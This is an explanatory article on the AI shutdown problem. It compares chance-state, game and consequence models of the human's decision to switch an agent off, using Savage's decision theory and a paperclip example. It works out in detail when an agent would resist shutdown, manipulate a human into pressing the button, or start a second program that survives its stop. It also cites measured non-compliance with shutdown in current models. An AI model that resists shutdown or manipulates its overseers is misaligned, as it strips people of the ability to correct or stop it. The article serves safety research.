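# The human shutdown decision in models of AI agents: chance state, opposing move or part of the consequence

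## Acts, states and consequences in the shutdown problem

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that people can switch off and that does useful work until they do. An agent here is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, for instance by browsing the web, running code or moving a robot arm. For most goals, an agent that stops achieves less than one that keeps going, so a capable agent may have a reason to keep itself running even though nobody gave it that aim. The problem belongs to AI safety, and most of the formal work on it borrows from decision theory, the study of how a choice should depend on what the chooser values and believes.

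Researchers have formally modeled a human's decision whether to switch off an AI agent in three ways. The decision can be a chance event, like the weather. It can be the move of a second player, who has aims and information. Or it can be part of the result, something the agent has preferences about. The choice of model affects whether any incentive for the agent to interfere with the human can be represented.

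### What the agent has to do

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks for agents that meet three requirements:

1. They shut down when someone presses a shutdown button.
2. They do not try to prevent or cause the press.
3. They otherwise pursue goals competently.

Pressing the button sends the agent a signal to stop. The agent must obey that signal and, until then, leave the button working and in human hands. It must also be competent, which rules out an agent that never does anything. Thornley notes that if the only agents that accept shutdown are useless, developers may build useful agents that don't accept it. In what follows, "the press" means the human's decision to shut the agent down, pictured as pressing this button.

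Nate Soares and colleagues, who posed the problem in 2015, set more demanding requirements. Their "corrigible" agents would tolerate or assist attempts to alter them or turn them off, avoid manipulating or deceiving their programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' control as the system evolved. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares that list with Thornley's and then drops the ban on causing the shutdown button to be pressed, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, goes further and discusses giving an AI the goal of being off. The ban is still useful, because an agent with that goal may not stay on long enough to do its work, and Conitzer worries that it might first launch other powerful systems to make sure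 that its own shutdown had worked.

Current systems occasionally fail to meet the first requirement. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) gave seven recent models shutdown requests partway through recorded tasks. None complied every time, but overall non-compliance was low, between 0.8% and 3.6% depending on the type of task.

### Savage's framework

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) describes choice under uncertainty in terms of states, consequences and acts. A state is a description of the world that settles everything relevant to the choice. Exactly one state is true, and the chooser does not know which. A consequence is anything that may happen to the chooser. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state.

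In Savage's example, a cook making an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. The states are "good" and "rotten". Breaking the egg into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet in the good state, and no omelet and five wasted eggs in the rotten one. In Savage's theory, the act is that pair of results. Breaking the egg into a saucer first is a different act because it gives a six-egg omelet in the good state and a five-egg omelet in the rotten one, with a saucer to wash in both.

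The scheme can handle more complicated decisions. If the cook does not know whether one bad egg spoils an omelet, the modeller splits each state in two, one for each answer. If one decision leads to another, the modeller lists whole plans as acts, such as breaking the egg into the bowl and having toast if that goes wrong. The modeller can include an agent's later response to a shutdown button in its act in the same way. Savage had no general rule for how much of the world to put into a model, and thought it a matter of judgment and experience. Modellers can therefore put the button press in different parts of their models of recognisably the same agent.

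An agent that follows Savage's theory ranks acts by expected utility. For an act f,

U(f) = Σₛ P(s) · u(f(s))

where the sum runs over the states s, P(s) is the agent's probability for s, and u(f(s)) is the utility of the consequence that f yields in s. Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* works the formula through for an umbrella. Say that having the umbrella in the rain has utility 0, carrying it on a dry day −1, getting wet −10, and going without it on a dry day 0. If the probability of rain is 0.3, taking the umbrella has expected utility 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.7, and leaving it has 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 0 = −3. So the umbrella comes along. The chance of rain is the same in both sums, and nothing in the notation P(s) would let it differ.

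### Savage's axioms

Savage started from preferences among acts and derived the probabilities and utilities in the formula from conditions on those preferences. Preferring f to g means, roughly, choosing f when those two are the only options. Four of his seven postulates matter for the shutdown problem.

The first is ordering, which combines completeness and transitivity. Completeness means that, of any two acts, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Savage suggests that if two acts are equivalent, an arbitrarily small bonus added to either should tip the choice. Transitivity means that an agent that ranks f at least as high as g, and g at least as high as h, ranks f at least as high as h. Titelbaum had a student who claimed to prefer eating out to cooking, a friend's cooking to eating out, and his own cooking to the friend's. Those preferences violate transitivity, and acting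 on them could take him from home to a restaurant, then to the friend's house, and back home to cook.

Savage considered giving up completeness, so that some pairs of acts would be incomparable. He guessed that this would prove "a blind alley", but allowed that only an enthusiastic attempt could settle the matter. Some recent work on shutdown makes such an attempt.

The sure-thing principle is the best known of the postulates. Savage introduces it with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property shortly before an election. He would buy if he knew that the Republican was going to win, and he would buy if he knew that the Democrat was, so he buys without waiting to find out. The formal axiom is a little different. Take a set of states E (an "event", in Savage's terms) and two acts that differ only inside E, both giving the result h outside it. Write them fEh and gEh. Then, for any other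 shared result h′,

fEh is at least as good as gEh if and only if fEh′ is at least as good as gEh′.

In other words, the states in which two acts agree should play no part in the choice between them.

The sure-thing principle has critics for reasons unrelated to AI. The economist Maurice Allais imagined a lottery with 100 tickets. Gamble A pays $1 million whichever ticket is drawn. Gamble B pays nothing on ticket 1, $5 million on tickets 2 to 11 and $1 million on the rest. Many people choose A. But if the $1 million that both gambles pay on tickets 12 to 100 is replaced with nothing, many of the same people switch to B. Switching violates the principle because only the part the gambles share has changed, and no assignment of utilities to sums of money can reproduce the pattern. Allais thought these choices were rational. So a model of shutdown that conflicts with the sure-thing principle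 is not mistaken for that reason alone, but anyone who proposes one needs to explain what replaces the principle.

Savage also requires tastes to be state-independent. If an agent prefers one consequence to another, it must keep that preference given any event that it does not regard as virtually impossible. Savage tests this on someone who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket before a picnic. The person prefers the bathing suit, but would reverse the choice on learning that the picnic was nowhere near water. Savage replies that owning a bathing suit is not a consequence. The consequences are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a beach with a new racket while the others swim, and tastes among these do not change with the location. The reply works, but it means the axiom holds only if the modeller's description of each consequence includes every circumstance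 that affects its value. For an artificial agent, whether it is still running may be such a circumstance.

Finally, the axiom of comparative probability requires that which of two events an agent would rather bet on not depend on the size or kind of the prize. Savage imagines a person who holds a brown egg and a white egg and can win a dollar by naming one that turns out to be good. Someone who bets on the brown egg for a dollar should also bet on it for a penny. The axiom lets an observer infer the agent's probabilities from its bets. Karni, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2022), in *David Schmeidler's contributions to decision theory*, point out that it also tacitly relies on state-independent tastes. A fur coat is a better prize than a short-sleeved shirt in a frost and a worse one in a heatwave, so a bet with those prizes is a poor guide to what the bettor thinks about the temperature.

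Of Savage's other, more technical postulates, one excludes an agent that is indifferent between all consequences, and another requires that the states divide finely enough to give every event a numerical probability. Together, the seven postulates imply a unique probability function P and a utility function u that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales.

Savage meant these axioms mainly as a check on his own consistency, much as one uses logic. Thornley proposes a different use, which he calls constructive decision theory, in which we consider which conditions we want an artificial agent to satisfy and how to train an agent that satisfies them. On this approach, violating an axiom is not automatically a defect. If a set of plausible conditions together implies that an agent will tamper with its shutdown button, a designer who wants to rule out tampering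 has to find a condition the agent can violate while remaining useful.

### Lotteries instead of states

An earlier set of axioms, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, does without states altogether. The objects of preference are lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, and the probabilities are given from the start. Write pL + (1 − p)N for the compound lottery that leads to lottery L with probability p and to lottery N otherwise. The axioms are:

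- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- Independence: L is at least as good as M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N is at least as good as pM + (1 − p)N, for every lottery N and every p above 0.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, then some mixture of L and N is better than M and some other mixture of L and N is worse than M, with both mixtures giving each part a probability above 0.

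Continuity rules out treating any outcome as so terrible that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking for something better. As Thoma observes in *Decision Theory*, independence plays much the same role as the sure-thing principle, since it requires that what two lotteries share not affect the choice between them. An agent that satisfies all four axioms ranks lotteries by expected utility.

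For the shutdown problem, the relevant difference between the two theories is how they assign probabilities. Savage's agent evaluates every act with the same probability function over states. Each lottery has its own probabilities over outcomes, so an action that makes an early shutdown likely and one that makes it unlikely are two different lotteries, and the theory needs no adjustment to handle them. But a lottery specifies only how likely each outcome is, not who or what brings it about.

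### Two assumptions that are not on the list

Savage's set-up also rests on two assumptions that he did not number among his postulates. One is act-state independence, which means that the agent's choice does not affect which state obtains or how probable it is. Karni and colleagues build this into their definition of states, as contingencies that decision makers do not know and that lie "outside their control". Encyclopedia.com's entry *Decision Theory* frames it as a condition on belief, namely that the agent does not think it can causally influence which state obtains. The umbrella problem satisfies the assumption because carrying an umbrella does not affect whether it rains. Where an act would affect a state, Savage leaves it to the modeller to redescribe the acts and states so that they are independent. A model that treats the pressing of the shutdown button as a state violates the assumption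 if the agent can block the button.

The other assumption is that for each consequence there is a constant act, which gives that consequence in every state. Savage needs these acts because he defines preference between two consequences as preference between the corresponding constant acts, and his axiom on state-independent tastes uses that definition. Thoma calls this Savage's most controversial assumption. It implies, for instance, that some act would bring her great happiness even if the apocalypse came tomorrow, and completeness then requires her to rank that act against all the others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Gaifman and Liu showed in 2018 that two distinct constant acts are enough for essentially Savage's result. Even so, constant acts are awkward when a consequence includes the agent's own shutdown, because the constant act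 for that consequence would have to shut the agent down even in states where nobody presses anything.

### The paperclip agent

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) gives a small numerical example that can be used to compare the three models. The paper proposes training agents to have no preference about how long they run. The agent in the example cares only about making paperclips, the usual illustration of a goal that no human would endorse. It recognises that humans want to shut it down and can either Allow this or Resist.

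If the agent allows shutdown, it makes 1 clip in the first time step. It then stops with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1, it runs for a second step and makes 2 more clips before stopping, for a total of 3. If it resists, the effort keeps it from making a clip in the first step, but the probability that it stops after that step falls to 0.1, and the probability that it runs for a second step rises to 0.9.

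| | Stops early | Stops late | Expected clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | probability 0.9, 1 clip | probability 0.1, 3 clips | 1.2 |
| Resist | probability 0.1, 0 clips | probability 0.9, 2 clips | 1.8 |

The expected totals are 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 for Allow and 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for Resist. An agent that maximises expected paperclips therefore resists, even though Allow yields one more clip than Resist whether the agent stops early or late. Resist has the higher expected total only because it makes stopping late more likely, and both acts yield more clips when the agent stops late. With the clip counts held fixed, the expected total for Resist is 2 times its chance of stopping late, so it exceeds Allow's 1.2 whenever that chance is above 0.6.

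Thornley does not specify how the agent resists. The simplest reading here is that Resist is an act the agent performs beforehand to make the press less likely, and that stopping early is the result if the press occurs anyway.

Thornley uses the word "state" differently from Savage in both of his papers, and he warns of this in footnotes to each. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step in an environment, a state is the condition of the environment at one time. Examples are "the agent is still running at the second step" and what Thornley calls a "shutdown-influencing state", a situation in which the agent can affect whether someone presses the button. A state in Savage's sense, often called a state of nature, is a way the world might be for all the agent knows, and it has no date in Savage's theory. Below, "state" without qualification has Savage's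 sense.

In a chance-state model, the columns of the table are two states, "the human presses" and "the human does not press", and the agent assigns a probability to each. Thornley's 2024 paper draws the press as a chance node in a decision tree, but there the probability of a press depends on what the agent does.

In a game model, the human is a second player who has reasons for pressing or not pressing. The 0.9 and the 0.1 are then predictions of how that person would respond to Allow and to Resist. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown this way, as a special case of a game in which a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences. The best-known result of this kind comes from the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. As *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) summarises it, an AI accepts shutdown if it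 is optimising a human's utility but is uncertain what that utility is.

A consequence model represents the press by its effect on the agent's career. "One clip, stopped early" and "two clips, stopped late" are then consequences that differ in when the agent stops as well as in the number of clips. The agent may prefer one to the other, be indifferent between them, or, as in Thornley's 2025 proposal, lack a preference between them no matter how many clips are added to either.

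## The shutdown decision as a chance state

The simplest model treats the shutdown decision the way Savage treats the rotten egg, as a fact about the world that the agent does not know. For the paperclip agent, the two states are "stopped early" and "stopped late", and each act produces a certain number of clips in each state.

| | Stopped early | Stopped late |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 |

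Since Savage's agent uses the same probabilities for every act, there is a single probability p of stopping early. Counting each clip as one unit of utility,

U(Allow) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3 = 3 − 2p

U(Resist) = p × 0 + (1 − p) × 2 = 2 − 2p

Allow yields exactly one more expected clip than Resist, whatever p is. At p = 0.9, Allow yields 1.2 and Resist 0.2, and at p = 0.1 they yield 2.8 and 1.8. But the agent in Thornley's example expects 1.2 clips from Allow, where p is 0.9, and 1.8 from Resist, where p is 0.1. No single p fits both actions, because the agent's probability of stopping early depends on what it does.

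Write a for the probability of stopping early if the agent allows, and r for the probability if it resists. Then

U(Resist) − U(Allow) = 2(a − r) − 1

Under either act, stopping late is worth 2 clips more than stopping early, and resisting loses 1 clip. Resisting therefore increases the expected number of clips if it cuts the probability of an early stop by more than 0.5. In Thornley's example it cuts that probability by 0.8, for an expected net gain of 0.6 clips. Savage's formula requires a and r to be equal, so resisting would lose 1 clip and gain nothing.

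### Why dominance reasoning fails

A shorter argument for Allow needs no probabilities. Whether the agent is going to stop early or late, it makes more clips by allowing, so it should allow. This argument relies on what Titelbaum calls the Dominance Principle, that an agent should prefer one act to another if its outcome is better in every state. Savage's formula implies the principle because it gives each column the same weight in both sums.

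The argument assumes that the agent's choice doesn't change the probabilities of the columns. Thornley compares his example with a case from the philosopher James Joyce, in which that assumption fails. A shady character asks you for $10 to protect your car while you are away. Whether you come back to an intact windshield or a smashed one, you would rather not have paid. It doesn't follow that you should refuse, because paying makes a smashed windshield much less likely. In the shutdown example, the clip that the agent gives up by resisting corresponds to the $10, and stopping early corresponds to the smashed windshield.

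Joyce published the case in 1999, but similar cases appeared in the 1960s in Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* and Robert Nozick's work on Newcomb's problem. In one of Jeffrey's examples, a country must decide whether to arm itself with nuclear weapons, knowing that its rival will do the same. In Titelbaum's version, war has utility −100 if both countries have the weapons and −50 if neither does, while peace has utility 0 with the weapons and 50 without them. Disarming is better whether or not there is a war. But someone who believes in deterrence might put the probability of war at 0.1 if the country arms and 0.8 if it disarms. Arming then has expected utility −10 and disarming −30.

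Titelbaum points out that the arithmetic resembles Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. The baseball player David Justice had a better batting average than Derek Jeter in both 1995 and 1996, but Jeter had the better average over the two years combined because most of his at-bats came in 1996, a good year for both players. Similarly, Resist does worse than Allow in each column, but it puts the agent in the better column nine times out of ten.

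Given what the paperclip agent wants, its choice of Resist is not a mistake. The mistake would be to read the two columns and conclude that the agent will allow shutdown. An agent that reasoned this way itself would behave as its designers hope, but only because it had overlooked its own effect on the button, and it might stop overlooking that as it became more capable. (Thornley's POST-agents also choose Allow, and whether they make Joyce's error is a separate dispute that turns on their preferences.)

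### Causal and probabilistic independence

Dominance reasoning requires states to be independent of acts, but which of two kinds of independence it needs is disputed. A state is probabilistically independent of an act if supposing that the agent performs the act does not change the state's probability, so that P(s | a) = P(s). It is causally independent if the act makes no difference to whether the state obtains. Dorst's *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* gives a definition from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, on which a state is causally independent of the choice between two acts if it would obtain under one exactly when it would obtain under the other.

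Nozick described a case where an act is evidence for a state but does not affect it, in a letter that Gardner published in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died of a painful inherited disease that strikes in the middle thirties, and T did not carry the gene. People who inherit the gene also inherit a tendency toward scholarly behaviour. The man is choosing between graduate school and professional baseball, and he would be somewhat happier as an academic whether or not he dies young. Choosing graduate school would be evidence that S is his father and therefore that he has the disease. Nozick calls it "perfectly wild" to play baseball for that reason, since the man's choice cannot change who his father is.

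Nozick once formulated the rule that dominance reasoning is legitimate only if the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. He later rejected it because of cases like the disease case, where this condition fails but the dominance argument for graduate school is still sound. On his view, whether dominance reasoning is legitimate depends on whether the acts influence the states.

The paperclip example can be changed to have the same structure. Suppose that technicians have installed one of two versions of the agent, and that a sealed timer will stop it. One version usually allows shutdown, and the technicians usually give it a short run. The other usually resists, and they usually give it a long run so that they can study it. The agent doesn't know which version it is. Its probability of stopping early is 0.9 if it allows shutdown and 0.1 if it resists, as before. But resisting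 now has no effect on when the agent stops. It leaves the agent with one fewer clip and is only evidence that the timer has longer to run.

### Three formulas for expected utility

Let u(a, s) be the utility of the result of act a in state s. The three formulas differ only in the probability they assign to each state.

- Savage: U(a) = Σₛ P(s) · u(a, s)
- Jeffrey: U(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · u(a, s)
- Causal: U(a) = Σₛ P(a □→ s) · u(a, s)

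In Jeffrey's formula, P(s | a) is the probability of the state given that the agent performs the act. In the causal formula, a □→ s stands for "if the agent were to perform a, s would obtain". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Stalnaker proposed this version in a letter of 1972, and Gibbard and Harper developed it in 1978. With the two states in the table, the formulas give these results:

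| | The agent can affect the press | A sealed timer stops the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Savage | Allow, by 1 clip | Allow, by 1 clip |
| Jeffrey | Resist, 1.8 to 1.2 | Resist, 1.8 to 1.2 |
| Causal | Resist, 1.8 to 1.2 | Allow, by 1 clip |

Savage would say that the top left entry results from the modeller's picking the wrong states, not from his theory. Briggs (2014) observes in *Lecture 3* that Savage's framework has no good way to represent the independence he requires, at least if independence is a matter of probability. Savage's agent has probabilities for states but not for its own acts, so P(s | a) is undefined. A modeller who makes the press a state therefore cannot detect the mistake from the mathematics.

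Jeffrey's formula removes the restriction by assigning probabilities to acts as well as states. It agrees with Savage's when acts and states are probabilistically independent and each act has exactly one outcome in each state. Its weakness is that P(s | a) measures how strongly an act indicates a state, whether or not the act helps cause it. The formula therefore favours Resist even when the timer is sealed.

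Philosophers still disagree about whether this is a weakness. They usually argue over Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. You can take just the closed box or also take an open box containing $1,000. Jeffrey's formula favours taking one box, and the causal formula favours taking both. In a 2009 survey of more than three thousand philosophers that Titelbaum cites, 31.4% accepted or leaned toward taking both and 21.3% toward taking one. Spencer and Wells argue in *Why Take Both Boxes?* that dominance reasoning can fail even when the acts have no causal influence on the states, though they still favour taking both boxes. For shutdown, the dispute matters when an agent's act is a sign of a decision that people have already made. If the agent can block the button, both formulas favour resisting.

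Jeffrey himself thought that taking both boxes was right, and for a time he tried to repair his theory with a condition called ratifiability. An act is ratifiable if it is still the best option once the agent supposes that it will choose that act. The condition works in the sealed-timer case, because only Allow is ratifiable. If the agent supposes that it will resist, its probability of stopping early is 0.1, and Allow would yield 2.8 clips to Resist's 1.8. If the agent supposes that it will allow, the probability is 0.9, and Allow still yields more, 1.2 clips to 0.2.

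However, the same calculation would rule out Resist in the original example, where resisting works. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, avoids this by applying the condition only to states outside the agent's influence. But identifying those states requires a causal judgment, and Jeffrey had designed his system to do without causal notions. Skyrms adds that Savage's formula gives the right answers if the modeller chooses states that the acts cannot influence. For shutdown, those states could describe how the human would respond to each act, which would make the chance-state model more like a game.

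An agent may also be unsure whether resisting would work. In an earlier formula of Skyrms's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia sets out, the agent calculates its expected utility under each hypothesis about the things it cannot influence, then averages the results, weighting each by the probability of its hypothesis. Suppose the agent gives probability k to the hypothesis that resisting cuts the chance of an early stop from 0.9 to 0.1, and 1 − k to the hypothesis that resisting leaves it at 0.9. Allow yields 1.2 either way. Resist yields 1.8k + 0.2(1 − k), or 0.2 + 1.6k, so the agent prefers to resist only if k is above 0.625. The chance-state model is the special case in which k is 0.

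### Apparent violations of Savage's axioms

An agent whose acts affect the probability of a press looks irrational if a modeller describes its choices using only the states "stopped early" and "stopped late". Suppose that allowing yields 1 clip if the agent stops early, resisting yields 0, and both yield h clips if it stops late. With the probabilities from Thornley's example, allowing has an expected total of 0.9 + 0.1h and resisting has 0.9h. If h is 3, the totals are 1.2 and 2.7, so the agent resists. If h is 0, they are 0.9 and 0, so it allows. Under the sure-thing principle, h should not affect the choice, because both acts yield h if the agent stops late. It matters to this agent because resisting makes stopping late far more likely than allowing does.

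The choice at h = 3 also seems to violate the axiom on state-independent tastes. The two acts differ only in the early column, and the agent picks the one with fewer paperclips there. Someone who saw only the two columns might conclude that the agent dislikes paperclips when it is about to stop.

The agent's bets don't reveal a consistent probability either. Suppose someone promises it 100 extra clips if it stops late. It resists, as it would have anyway, and the promise adds 90 clips to its expected total. If the promise is for stopping early instead, the agent switches to Allow, and its expected total rises from 1.8 to 91.2, a gain of 89.4. An observer who inferred probabilities from these gains would put a late stop at 0.9 and an early stop at about 0.89, which add up to more than 1.

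Even the ordering axiom seems to fail. An act that costs the agent a clip and has no effect on the button yields 0 clips if shutdown comes early and 2 if it comes late, just as Resist does. Savage defines an act by its results in each state, so the two count as the same act, yet the agent expects 1.8 clips from Resist and 0.2 from the other.

None of this shows that the agent is confused. It can satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms when choosing between the lotteries that its acts produce, and Savage's too if the modeller picks states that the agent cannot influence. This matters for anyone looking for an axiom that a safe agent could violate, because an apparent violation of the sure-thing principle may only show that the agent has power over the button and is using that power competently.

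### When the model is right

The chance-state model is accurate when the agent's acts don't change the probability of shutdown. A sealed timer fits, as long as the agent's choice isn't evidence about its setting. So does a random hardware fault that is equally likely whatever the agent does. A human with a button fits too, if the agent can't reach the button and the human's decision doesn't depend on what the agent does.

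The model can also predict the choices of an agent that does affect the press but doesn't know it. An agent that has never heard of the button has no reason to give up a clip to stop someone pressing it. But the model may still be wrong about what will happen to the agent. If the agent's work alarms the operators, for instance, they will stop it early more often than it expects. Agents may not stay ignorant of shutdown, though. Thornley expects useful agents to need web browsers, code executors and an awareness of the wider world, and he thinks that they are then bound to recognise that shutdown is possible.

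### Safely interruptible agents

An agent that learns by trial and error can come to avoid interruption without any concept of a shutdown button. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, which earns it nothing. The robot treats these interruptions as part of the task, so it now has more reason to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to prefer the outdoor job.

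Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to make the interruption a temporary change in the agent's behaviour instead of an event in its environment. An interruption scheme has three parts:

- a function I that gives, for each history of actions and observations, a number between 0 and 1 for whether to interrupt the agent. It might respond to a signal from an operator's remote control, or to the robot's being on the verge of a cliff.
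- a sequence of numbers θₜ, also between 0 and 1, that limits how often interruptions take effect at each time t.
- an interruption policy, which controls the agent while the interruption lasts. It might simply stop all motion.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. If π is the agent's ordinary policy and h its history so far, the probability that it takes action a is

θₜ I(h) · π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θₜ I(h)) · π(a | h)

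where π_INT is the interruption policy. Orseau and Armstrong stress that θₜ and I do not represent the probability that a human presses the button. They represent the probability that the agent obeys once someone has pressed it, and they belong to the agent, not to the environment.

A policy π is safely interruptible if an agent that learns under repeated interruptions still ends up acting as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. More precisely, the definition compares two expected rewards at each point the interrupted agent reaches: the reward from following π without further interruption and the reward from the best possible policy. For any I and any interruption policy, there must be a sequence θₜ rising to 1 for which the gap between these rewards shrinks to zero over time. A weaker version requires only the average gap to shrink to zero.

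Agents that take interruptions into account can fail this test, as Orseau and Armstrong show with an environment that has two conditions. In the first, action b earns 0.9 and keeps the agent where it is, while action a earns 1 and moves it to the second. In the second, a also earns 1, but an interruption forces the agent to take b, which earns 0. Each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's. Without interruptions, always taking a is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2, and always taking b is worth 1.8. But if interruptions take effect at least half the time, the value of taking a falls below 1.75. An agent that expects interruptions therefore does best by staying in the first condition, where they never happen. Like the paperclip agent, it accepts a slightly worse result at each step to avoid being stopped.

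Whether a learning agent picks up this habit depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning and Sarsa are standard algorithms that estimate Q(x, a), the total reward expected after taking action a in condition x. After each step, the agent moves its estimate toward a target, which is the reward r it has just received plus γ times the estimated value of the condition x′ it has reached, where γ discounts future reward.

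- Q-learning's target: r + γ · (the highest Q(x′, a′) for any action a′)
- Sarsa's target: r + γ · Q(x′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes next

Q-learning updates its estimates using the best available next action, even if an interruption makes the agent do something else. Its estimates therefore converge to the values for an uninterrupted agent, and Orseau and Armstrong prove that it is safely interruptible in the strong sense. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes, so the low value of a forced action lowers its estimate of whatever led there. They prove that Sarsa is not safely interruptible even in the weak sense, using the two-condition environment as the counterexample. Safe Sarsa, their slightly modified variant, draws the next action a′ from the agent's ordinary policy instead of using the action the interruption imposed, and is safely interruptible in the strong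 sense.

These proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every condition, so interruptions can't be certain to take effect. One schedule that works is θₜ = 1 − c/log t, where c is a constant no greater than 1, with the agent's rate of random exploration falling in proportion to 1/log t. The proofs also assume that the environment has finitely many conditions and that the agent can get from any of them to any other. The second assumption rules out both permanent shutdown and a button that the agent can break for good. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weak version of the result for an idealised agent that no computer could run, which learns to act optimally in every deterministic computable environment. They offer it as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because being shut down would reduce its expected reward.

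The counterexample depends on what the agent can influence. In their model, the agent can affect how often interruptions happen by moving toward or away from the conditions that trigger them, and a safely interruptible agent comes to disregard that influence. But the mechanism that carries out an interruption is built into the agent, and none of its actions can remove it. The definition also gives the agent no reason to protect the button, because an agent that acts as though nobody will interrupt it again has no reason to avoid wrecking the operator's remote control if the most rewarding route to its goal does so.

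### Preparing for a press and paying to prevent one

Acting as though no interruption will come has another drawback, which Orseau and Armstrong leave as an open problem. If people switch a robot off for an hour at 2 a.m. every night, they want it to get its work in order first, and an agent that ignores interruptions won't. The chance-state model handles this well. Suppose the paperclip agent can also hurry, making 2 clips in the first step and none in the second.

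| | Stopped early | Stopped late |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 |
| Hurry | 2 | 2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 |

Hurrying yields 2 clips whatever happens, and allowing yields 3 − 2p on average, so the agent hurries if p, its probability of stopping early, is above 0.5. It responds to the chance of a press without trying to change that chance. An agent that expected to stop early might also prepare in a less welcome way, by starting a second program that would keep making paperclips after the agent stopped. The model can represent that incentive too, because the second program raises the number of clips in the early column without changing p.

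The model cannot represent an incentive to change p. Resist is worth one clip less than Allow at every value of p from 0 to 1, so the agent won't resist whichever value the designer chooses. But the agent in Thornley's example would give up any amount below 1.6 clips to cut its chance of stopping early from 0.9 to 0.1.

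## When the value of a result depends on whether the button is pressed

The paperclip agent minds an early stop only because it then makes fewer clips. Another agent might also care about the stop itself. Suppose this agent gets one unit of utility per clip, plus a constant k if it is stopped early. It dislikes the early stop itself if k is negative and likes it if k is positive. A result of one clip has utility 1 + k after an early stop and 1 after a late one. Decision theorists call utility state-dependent when the same result has different utilities in different states, as it does here.

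### A constant that choices don't reveal

In the chance-state model, k makes no difference to what the agent chooses. Let p be the probability of stopping early. An act that yields x clips in the early state and y clips in the late one has expected utility

p(x + k) + (1 − p)y = px + (1 − p)y + pk

The term pk is the same for every act because p is. Adding it doesn't change the ranking of the acts, so Allow still beats Resist by one clip whether k is −1,000 or 1,000. Someone who watched the agent choose between every possible pair of acts would learn nothing about the value it assigns to being stopped.

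Karni and Schmeidler (1980) make the point more generally in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*. They use a version of Savage's theory in which an act gives a lottery over prizes in each state. Preferences among such acts leave a separate constant undetermined for every state. If the agent also ranks lotteries over prize-state pairs, the probabilities of the states differ from one option to the next. Only one constant is then left undetermined, and it is common to all the states, so k is no longer free.

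Karni and Schmeidler admit that it is hard to imagine anyone facing some of these comparisons. For example, a football fan would have to rank watching a game in the stadium in the rain against watching it at home while the sun shines. But they argue that people reveal such preferences when they change the probabilities themselves. For example, a traveller with life insurance who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land changes how long he is likely to live.

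An agent that can influence the shutdown button is in the traveller's position. Suppose it has a third act, Provoke, which ensures that the human presses the button. If manipulating the human doesn't reduce its output, the agent makes 1 clip if it stops early and 3 if it stops late, whichever act it chooses. The last column of the table subtracts one clip for each manipulation, as in Thornley's example.

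| | Probability of an early stop | Expected utility, free manipulation | Expected utility, manipulation costs 1 clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.9 | 1.2 + 0.9k | 1.2 + 0.9k |
| Resist | 0.1 | 2.8 + 0.1k | 1.8 + 0.1k |
| Provoke | 1 | 1 + k | k |

If manipulating the human carries no penalty, Resist beats Allow when 0.8k is less than 1.6, that is, when k is below 2. Provoke beats Allow when 0.1k is more than 0.2, that is, when k is above 2. At exactly 2, all three acts are worth 3, because the bonus for stopping early makes up for the two clips the agent loses by stopping. At any other value of k, the agent manipulates the human by choosing Resist or Provoke.

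Deducting one clip for Resist or Provoke creates a range of k in which the agent leaves the button alone. Resist now beats Allow only if k is below 0.75 (0.8k < 0.6), and Provoke beats Allow only if k is above 12 (0.1k > 1.2). Between 0.75 and 12, Allow is best. At k = 2, for instance, Allow is worth 3 and the other two are worth 2 each.

The range is lopsided because the human was probably going to press anyway. Resisting shifts the probability of an early stop by 0.8 and provoking shifts it by only 0.1, so provoking takes a much larger k to pay for itself. If manipulation costs c clips, the range runs from 2 − 1.25c to 2 + 10c. At a tenth of a clip it has shrunk to between 1.875 and 3. A designer who picks a k inside the range is therefore relying on manipulation to stay expensive, and it may get cheaper as the agent becomes more capable. (Soares and colleagues discuss a constant of this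 kind, and a method called utility indifference adjusts such a term so that the agent gains nothing by changing the chance of a press.)

### A multiplier that looks like a probability

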